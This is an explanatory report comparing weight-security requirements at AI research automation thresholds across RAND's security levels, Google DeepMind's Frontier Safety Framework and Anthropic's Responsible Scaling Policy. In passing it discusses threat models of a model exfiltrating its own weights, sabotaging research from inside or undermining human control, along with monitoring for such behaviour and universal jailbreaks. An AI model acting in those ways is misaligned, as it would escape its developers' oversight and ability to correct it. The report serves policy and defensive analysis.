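# Model weight security requirements at AI research automation thresholds

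## Model weights, research automation and RAND's security levels

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further to change what it does. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on systems they control, and customers only send requests and receive answers. These companies can refuse a request or close an account, but this prevents misuse only as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively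 meaningless".

Weights are attractive to steal because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Reproducing the weights takes computing power, training data and know-how, while a thief needs the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and hardware to run the model, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These prices are from 2024, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

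Weight theft is usually called exfiltration, meaning the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems by an outsider, an insider or the model itself. The developer still has its own file afterwards, so it may not notice the theft. It cannot update, monitor or switch off the stolen model, and the thief can make more copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe making the same point about open-weight models: "The original developer cannot control every copy or subsequent modification."

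Nevo and colleagues count one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft by a hostile intruder as of December 2025. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, because many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew about had never become public.

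### Why AI research is a different kind of capability

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which protections should be in place if a model turns out to have a given dangerous capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have one, and each framework includes a level at which a model speeds up AI research or takes it over. In this report, "research automation threshold" refers to any of these levels.

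Someone who steals a model that can do AI research can use it to help build the next model, which may have dangerous skills that the stolen one lacked, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. A stolen model that can help make biological weapons but can't do AI research is also dangerous, but it doesn't gain other skills on its own. A stolen model that can do AI research may also stay useful for longer. An ordinary stolen model falls behind as its developer trains better ones, but one that can improve models might let the thief keep up, at least partly.

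*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, or by a factor of roughly three per year (2^(12/8)). Human researchers found those improvements. If a stolen model could find more of them, its holder would gain efficiency each year in addition to the capabilities the weights had when stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that stolen weights could erase years of technological lead and worsen a race between countries, even if the model cannot automate research.

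How much such a model would help a thief in practice is disputed, because AI research requires chips for experiments as well as ideas. But the possibility that it could help explains why the three companies attach security requirements to research automation. The common measure of security for comparing those requirements comes from RAND.

### The 2024 report and its five classes of attacker

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* on 30 May 2024. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. The co-authors were Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott, all of RAND, and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the work. The first safety frameworks, which appeared in 2023, had no concrete plans for security measures, and the authors wanted to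 give developers and policymakers a shared way to describe how well a company protects its weights.

Nevo and colleagues drew on published material and interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and eight of those fourteen worked in security. The others were six government national security specialists, six people from the information security industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two insider threat specialists.

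RAND's researchers listed 38 routes by which someone might get at a set of weights. They asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only basic security, and revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops. They placed each protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding by the route it blocks, though they also adjusted the lists through consultation. The scale was derived systematically, but from pooled expert judgement rather than measured success rates in actual attacks on AI companies.

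The attacker classes carry the name "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each has a rough ceiling on staff, time and money:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the company |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
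| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
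| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes sort operations, so one country can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Whether a developer should worry about OC5 therefore depends on which governments are hostile and how badly they want its model. A model that automates AI research is an obvious target for an OC5 operation, for the reasons above, but the report covers frontier models in general and does not rank capabilities by how much states would want them.

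OC3 is unusual because it combines a group of ten skilled outsiders with a single disgruntled employee who has little money and legitimate access. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### The five security levels

The goal of each security level, SL1 to SL5, is to withstand the attacker class with the same number. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates a system needs at a minimum to meet the goal. Each benchmark includes all the measures in the lower ones. The table gives the goals and a selection of the measures.

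| Level | Goal | Kinds of measure in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | Regular software updates, multifactor login, access controls with a log, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, with managed encryption keys; tracking of copies; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Central storage, software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider threat programme, elite outside test teams, two independent layers of security |
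| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, protection of weights while in use, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, tight limits on suppliers, protection equal to that for US Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

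The steps from SL2 to SL3 and from SL3 to SL4 are larger than the numbering suggests. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that addresses them, mainly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and restricting what those people can do. From SL4 upwards, the defender has to assume a state opponent. The defender can no longer trust software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points, which may require setting up data centres differently. Security measures also reduce productivity and convenience much more than at lower levels.

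The goals are also worded less strongly than the labels suggest. An SL4 system should likely stop *most* standard state operations, while an SL5 system need only be one that could plausibly be claimed to meet its goal. Stopping most operations can be weak assurance against an opponent who keeps trying. To use invented numbers, if a system has a 95 percent chance of defeating any single OC4 operation, and various states make 20 independent attempts over the years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Nevo and colleagues likewise note that their scores describe a single operation and that the risk is higher over many attempts.

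### Goals, benchmarks and what the scale leaves open

Each security level has a goal, which is an outcome (this class of attacker will probably fail), and a benchmark, which is a set of example measures that the experts thought in mid-2024 would roughly produce that outcome. A company could implement every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still miss the SL3 goal, for instance because a less protected copy of the weights sits on a forgotten system. Extra effort on one kind of weakness doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Another company might reach the goal with somewhat different measures.

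For this reason, Nevo and colleagues write that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. RAND's press release (2024) likewise called them guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements. The warning matters when reading any developer's promise that mentions an SL number. If a developer says it has put the SL3 measures in place, an auditor can check that against a list. The claim that it would withstand a criminal syndicate is much stronger and harder to check, because the evidence comes from realistic test attacks and judgement.

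The measures listed for a security level can also become insufficient to meet its goal over time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay that proposes a national effort to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If ten people with $1 million can do more than they could in 2024, the 2024 list of measures may no longer be enough to meet the SL3 goal, even though the wording of the goal hasn't changed.

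The scale also does not specify which level a given model needs. Nevo and colleagues leave that choice to others, and say it should depend on the model's capabilities, on what is at stake for national security or competitiveness, and on whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. They mention a lively debate about how much security some models need, if any. A policy that requires SL4 for research automation can therefore take the definition of SL4 from RAND, but its writers still have to justify choosing that level.

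The report also covers only theft of weights, leaving aside source code, training data and research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues filled part of this gap in July 2026 with a parallel scale for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how behind better models. These insights are harder to guard than weights because they are also found in documents, conversations and people's memories. Access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable weight security as a precondition for protecting the insights. A developer whose model produces new research techniques would have both weights and insights to protect, though it might reasonably choose a different security level for each.

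### How feasible are SL4 and SL5?

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. These included gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. They wrote that achieving SL5, the highest level, was "currently not possible", and that nobody could defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states with off-the-shelf products. The missing measures might take, for example, five years to develop and deploy, and a company would probably need help from the national security community. The researchers concluded that it would be wise to start soon, long before anyone needed the measures.

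They gave no comparable verdict on SL4, but one important measure in its benchmark, confidential computing, was not yet ready for production use with model weights in mid-2024. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data even while a program is using it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step.

The experts agreed much less about the rest of the upper range. They largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks and disagreed somewhat over SL3. Views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the opinion that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the opinion that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and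 collaboration. The goals of SL4 and SL5 are therefore clear, but the measures listed under them are a compromise among people who disagreed about what works.

Later work has made parts of the scale more concrete. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for the middle level, adapted from the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, which a company could introduce step by step in six to 12 months. This is much closer to a checkable standard than the 2024 benchmark was. For the step from SL3 to SL4, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme under which smuggling weights out unnoticed would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

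The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants AI companies to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Its first product is a draft standard, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present as a first revision in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The June 2026 version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these need planning years ahead. The standard's target date is 2028 or 2029.

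The suggested date for SL5 has hardly moved. Five years from RAND's report would be 2029, and Thiergart (2025), in a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, spoke of making SL5 possible for American companies within three years, which is 2028. The agreement may be partly luck, because RAND's five years was only an example and would be counted from when somebody begins the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between security improvements that a coordinated effort could bring fairly quickly and those that would likely take years, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities.

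The clearest revision of the 2024 verdict is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which sets out a design for an SL5 facility that runs trained models and argues that proven technologies are enough to build one now. The facility would have fixed software and limited connections to the outside. These limits may be tolerable for a finished model that answers questions, but they suit research automation poorly. A model that does AI research is useful mostly inside the company, where people want to retrain it, connect it to changing code and have it run experiments on large clusters.

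SL5 is still unsolved for that kind of work. The draft standard lists open questions, several of which concern training. They include whether AI chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time, whether methods for checking what those chips are doing can cope with training and fine-tuning, and whether separate secure sites could safely share a network connection. If the sites cannot share one, developers would have to find a way to train one model across several sites while carrying the data between them on physical media.

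## Google DeepMind: a security level for each research capability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each capability that it treats as critical, with the highest levels for AI research. Each level is either taken from RAND's scale or adapted from it. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It was still the newest on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework refers to Google, not DeepMind, as the company that carries out the policy.

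The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capabilities at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google defines each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 has five CCLs. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation. The other two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D). For each CCL, Google recommends a minimum security level for the whole frontier AI field, and says its own security may often be higher.

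### The two research thresholds

| Threshold | What has to be true of the model | Recommended level | Measures that the level may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | People have used it to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than it was historically | SL3 | Measures in line with Security Level 2+ (Google's own level, described below), plus barriers to access by one person acting alone, hardened infrastructure and protection against data leaving |
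| ML R&D automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | SL4 | Measures in line with 2+ and SL3, plus isolated weights, stronger data centre security, further hardening and fewer points of attack |

Google gives no figure for how much faster progress must become to meet the acceleration threshold, and doesn't say which years count as historical. Read literally, the threshold excludes a newly trained model, however capable, until somebody has used it and progress has sped up. However, Google sets earlier "alert thresholds" to flag a model that is getting close.

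Google may use the pace of its own research, as well as test results, to judge whether a model has reached either research threshold. For misuse, it thinks tests have to be conservative, because outsiders may try much harder than the company's testers did to draw out a dangerous ability. But Google doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is reasonable evidence of what the model can do. That evidence is still hard to interpret, because a company's research can also speed up when it buys more chips or hires more people, and the framework doesn't explain how Google would separate those causes from the model's contribution.

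The automation threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The word "any" is slightly ambiguous, but it most naturally means whichever team one picks, so a model that could replace only nine teams out of ten would not meet the threshold. Because of the cost condition, a model that could do the work only at ten times the price would not meet it either.

According to Google, none of its models has yet reached either threshold. A heading in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage from the same report that lists the thresholds Google cannot rule out the model approaching, and neither research threshold is among them.

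### Why SL3 for acceleration

Google wants strong security at the acceleration threshold because a thief could use the model to develop more powerful ones. That could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, perhaps for a long time.

Google justifies not going above SL3 by saying that it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Suppose a company's researchers work twice as fast because a model writes their code, launches experiments on an internal cluster and reads the results. A thief who copies the weights gets the model, but not the internal code, the cluster or the researchers who know which experiments are worth running. The weights alone would give the thief only part of the speed-up. Google concludes that this counts against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation.

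The argument depends on how much of the speed-up a thief could recreate, which Google does not estimate. A criminal group would have to build nearly everything around the model. A state with its own AI laboratories, or a rival company, already has researchers, code and clusters, and might need only to adapt them. SL3 aims to stop attackers such as criminal groups but not state operations, so the argument is weakest for the attackers that SL3 leaves out.

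### Why SL4 for full automation

Google recommends "exceptional security" for models that can fully automate AI research, even though this may greatly reduce innovation. It argues that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in the other CCLs. The result could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman AI in hostile hands.

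Google does not say why the point about workflows no longer applies here. A likely reason is that a model able to do a whole team's work could also rebuild the tools around it, so the weights would hold most of the value. A thief would still need a lot of hardware, and Google's argument depends on the thief having it.

Google also doesn't explain why it stops at SL4, even though such a model would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 addresses. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which may have influenced the choice, but the framework doesn't mention this. The framework makes SL4 conditional on the whole field adopting it, a condition it doesn't attach to SL3 in the same way.

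The argument for SL4 covers both people and "AI systems" that gain unrestricted access to the model. Google notes that securing the weights also guards against a model exfiltrating itself.

### The lower level for misuse

For all three misuse CCLs, Google recommends Security Level 2+, a level that RAND's scale doesn't have. It takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. Google's examples include:

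- teams that deal only with insider risk, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and sealed-off environments for processing untrusted inputs
- test attacks that imitate well-resourced opponents, and a search for intruders backed by round-the-clock incident response.

Google's reasons differ by capability. It says some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so a leak could do great damage, but the people the model would help most have low to medium resources and probably couldn't steal it. Well-resourced states might want a model that helps with cyber attacks, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage. Manipulation would cause harm more slowly, and society has ways to resist it.

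These judgements use two tests: whether the people who would benefit most from a stolen model could actually steal it, and whether society could defend itself afterwards. Google uses the second test to justify higher security for AI research, because it is much less sure that society could defend itself in that case. It doesn't apply the first test to AI research, although that test would also support higher security. Exploiting an automated researcher takes chips and expertise on a large scale, and organisations with those resources are more likely to be able to carry out or pay for a serious theft.

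The 2+ level is closer to SL3 than RAND's SL2 is. SL3 is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, and 2+ already includes measures against both. At SL3, Google's footnote mostly adds technical restrictions, above all that nobody should be able to reach the weights alone. The two levels may therefore differ more in how reliably they stop these attackers than in which attackers they address.

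### RAND's goals without its lists

Google uses "security level 3" to mean controls "at a level generally aligned with" RAND's SL3. It specifies in a footnote that the alignment is with RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks, and supports this by quoting Nevo and colleagues' own warning about the benchmarks.

This is a fair reading of RAND, and it means Google has to keep up as attackers improve. But outsiders have little to check. Google's footnote on SL4 lists only what the level "may include" and omits specifics of RAND's benchmark, such as integrity tests for staff and four independent layers of security. Google also expects the concrete measures to change substantially and says it may settle them only when a model reaches the threshold.

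Google concedes in another footnote that the RAND framework "is not specifically designed to address this case", meaning security for models at the research thresholds. It uses RAND's scale because it knows of no more useful reference. Google doesn't say where the framework fits poorly, but there are at least two possible mismatches. RAND's attacker classes describe people with a certain amount of time and money, which is awkward to apply to a model that tries to copy itself out. In version 3.1, Google also asks for protection against unauthorised modification of weights, while RAND's 2024 report dealt with theft.

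### The risk acceptance test

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may skip this for small trials with trusted testers. It reassesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier conclusion. If a model has reached no threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable. A model that has reached a research threshold has to meet two conditions.

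One condition is that Google must judge that deployment mitigations have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. These mitigations include monitoring, limits on what the model can do and training that makes it behave well. The condition applies to external release and to "high-risk internal deployment", which includes using the model inside Google to automate AI research, but not to further development of the model.

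The security condition has no such exemption. Google must find the weights adequately protected before it deems either deployment or further development acceptable. On paper, Google should neither release nor keep developing a model at the automation threshold if its security is poor. This makes sense because a thief can take weights that a company has never released.

To meet the security condition, Google can either apply the recommended level or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Its examples of grounds for that assessment include existing measures that match or exceed those on other models with similar capabilities or risks, and a judgement that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. These are only examples, so other grounds are possible. SL3 and SL4 are therefore default levels, not strict minimums. Google could continue to train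 a model at the automation threshold with SL3 protection and still follow its framework if it concluded that SL3 was adequate.

It matters a great deal who concludes that less than the recommended security level is adequate, and on what evidence. For deployment, an "appropriate governance function" inside Google has to approve a risk assessment and a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable). For security, the framework mentions penetration testing (test attacks on Google's own systems) and other assessments. Google does not promise in the framework to publish a finding that a lower level is adequate. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments.

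*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new version overall but argues that the framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. It also says the governance section doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The criticism applies especially to the security condition, because an internal judgement can replace the recommended level altogether.

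### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

| Version | Lower research threshold | Upper research threshold | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Could greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory if widely used, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour | None assigned |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools | SL3 and SL4 |
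| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Can automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a comparable total cost | SL3 and SL4 |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged | SL3 and SL4 |

The first edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* appeared 13 days before RAND's final report and referred to an earlier RAND working paper. It had its own security scale, from 0 to 4, with rough RAND equivalents. At level 4, which Google put at about RAND's fifth level, special hardware would protect the weights in use, and people would generally have no access to them. Google had not yet decided which capability needed which level. But it promised that if a model passed its early warning tests before the right protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model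 from reaching a critical capability level without appropriate security.

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced Google's own scale with RAND's security levels. It assigned SL3 and SL4 to the research thresholds and SL2 to every other misuse threshold. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced that version, explained that uncontrolled spread of these research abilities could make it much harder for society to manage the pace of AI development. Version 2.0 also weakened the commitment to stop, saying that if available protections were not sufficient, the response "may involve" a hold on deployment or development.

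The numerical examples in the first two versions were demanding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If that pace doubled, the yearly gain would be ninefold (3²), and if it tripled, 27-fold (3³). The comparison is loose because version 2.0 referred to AI progress in general, not only to algorithms, but it shows roughly how large an acceleration Google had in mind.

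Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the figure and the reference years, and changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". In its post on that version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions. That is plausible for the automation threshold, because a Google team is easier to picture than a whole research pipeline. But the acceleration threshold became vaguer, and it now leaves out models that could speed up research but haven't yet. Version 3.0 also added the argument about workflows. The level was already SL3, so the argument supported an existing choice rather than lowering the level.

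The same version moved AI research from the misuse category into its own category. Until then, Google had described the danger mainly as hostile people using the model. It now added that a model with these abilities might be better at undermining human control, and that companies might be tempted to deploy it more widely and at higher risk because it is useful. Google also replaced the language about putting development on hold with the acceptance test. A model that fails the test may not be developed further, so the effect could be similar, but Google could now decide that its existing security was adequate.

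Version 3.1 left the research thresholds, their security levels and the reasons for them unchanged. Google raised the security level for the misuse thresholds from SL2 to 2+ but kept its explanations almost word for word. The footnotes now describe SL3 as 2+ with additions, rather than SL2 with additions, so the measures suggested for research models grew too. Google also removed the words "for example" before the two conditions of the acceptance test, so they now read as requirements.

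Version 3.1 also merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 3.0 had treated misalignment separately and tentatively, with two thresholds for models that might evade human oversight. Google dropped the higher threshold and kept the lower one as a "tracked capability level" for significant but not severe harm. Google does not recommend a RAND security level for a model that reaches the tracked level, and only has to find the model's security adequate.

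## Anthropic: a plan for the company and a higher standard for the industry

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Like Google, Anthropic recommends security of roughly RAND's SL4 for models that can automate AI research. Since February 2026, however, it has addressed this recommendation to the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following it if other companies don't. Its own plan for such a model doesn't specify a security level. In 2025, Anthropic still had a rule that required it to meet security standards tied to research automation.

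### The 2025 rule

The rule used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. ASL-2 was the default, and more dangerous models needed ASL-3 or higher. Each level had a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025), which took effect on 14 May, kept both.

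| Threshold | What the model can do | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely | ASL-3 Security Standard |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling" | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, though Anthropic expected that it might need more |

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic also had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own aims. It expected to need one at AI R&D-5 too.

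Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the training compute, effective compute has grown tenfold. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. The product is about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if one year brought two years' worth of this progress, which is 35², or 1,225. Anthropic rounded that to about 1,000. Squaring magnifies any error in the inputs, and the factor of 3 was an informal estimate.

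The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic had to model the threats, align its controls with recognised security frameworks, and plan audits that included independent testing by expert attackers. It expected the work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Anthropic listed Nevo and colleagues' RAND report as guidance to follow where appropriate, but did not define ASL-3 as a RAND level.

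Anthropic said the ASL-4 Security Standard was meant to protect against theft by state-level adversaries, but it never published a list of requirements. No one could therefore have checked whether the company met the security standard for its upper research threshold.

If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who was in charge of the policy) could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, Anthropic said it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train a model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. But Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

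### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed little besides the treatment of insiders. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees working under a state's influence, from the threats that the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against. It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 later that month.

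In a footnote, Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insider risk by access, without reference to skill, money or motive. Basic insider risk comes from people who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insider risk comes from anyone who has standing access or can request temporary access. A researcher with a grudge and no training in espionage would count as a sophisticated insider if their job allowed them to request access. So although "internal employees" stayed on the list of attackers in scope, the standard no longer had to stop the employees best placed to take the weights.

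This puts the ASL-3 Security Standard below the goal of RAND's SL3, which includes stopping insiders with legitimate access. Anthropic may have had controls that the standard didn't require, and it said it was working on stronger protection against insiders in preparation for higher levels.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each capability that called for ASL-3. For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals on any topic) than from theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. But the number of such employees is a poor measure of the risk, because a single thief could publish the weights for anyone to use.

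Anthropic wrote that the threats at AI R&D-4 "generally do not depend on model weight theft". It was thinking of a model that sabotages the company's work from inside. If the threats don't depend on theft, it is a little odd that Anthropic met this threshold with a standard that tested resistance to theft. Some of the same controls probably also limit what a model can tamper with, but Anthropic didn't make that argument in the change log. Google, by contrast, justifies SL3 at its own lower research threshold by what a thief could do with the model.

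### Two columns from version 3.0 onwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now uses the ASLs only as names for the protections it already has in place. For future capabilities, a table lists Anthropic's own plan for each threshold in one column and "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same two columns.

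Under the industry column's standard for automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that no user or team, including teams backed by the most capable states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic says this "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". The argument should also cover malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Finally, it should establish that the model was not trained with dangerous goals or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for some other reason.

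The insider requirement is far stricter than the 2025 rule. Anthropic now thinks the industry should be able to withstand attacks by the insiders it had excluded from the scope of ASL-3.

The SL4 figure fits less well with the argument for it. SL4 is meant to protect against states' standard operations, but a research model might attract their top-priority ones. A developer with SL4 security would struggle to argue that theft by one of the most capable states was not significantly more likely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic does qualify the figure with "likely" and "roughly", and it says that security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or governments inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so the right level could be higher or lower than SL4, depending on who joined.

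In the company column for the same threshold, Anthropic promises to:

- fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development activities, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models
- assess systematically how its models behave and what they are inclined to do
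- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

The moonshots and the logging are most relevant to weight theft. Logging helps to detect a thief, and the moonshots might eventually lead to much stronger defences. But promising to complete a research project doesn't commit Anthropic to protecting a model to a given standard. Anthropic could keep every promise in the column and still have weights that a state could steal.

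Anthropic is more confident about some other thresholds than about automated research. For models that help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it expects to continuously meet the standard it sets out for the industry, though it cautions that attackers adapt. It says much the same about models that could sabotage high-stakes work. For automated research, it only expects to "lead the industry" in risk-reducing practices, and says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

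Version 3.0 dropped the requirement to move up to ASL-4, but Anthropic's plan for itself still sets a minimum level of security. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help make those known kinds of weapons, and Anthropic (2026) writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its most powerful models already have this ability. A Claude model that automated AI research would almost certainly have it too, so in practice it would get at least the security Anthropic has now.

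### What counts as automated research now

Version 3.4 has one threshold for research automation, and a model can reach it in either of two ways.

The simpler way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to do all the work of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5". This seems to mean that the models could cost up to five times as much as the staff and still count. A model that could do the work of all but a few specialists would not meet this test.

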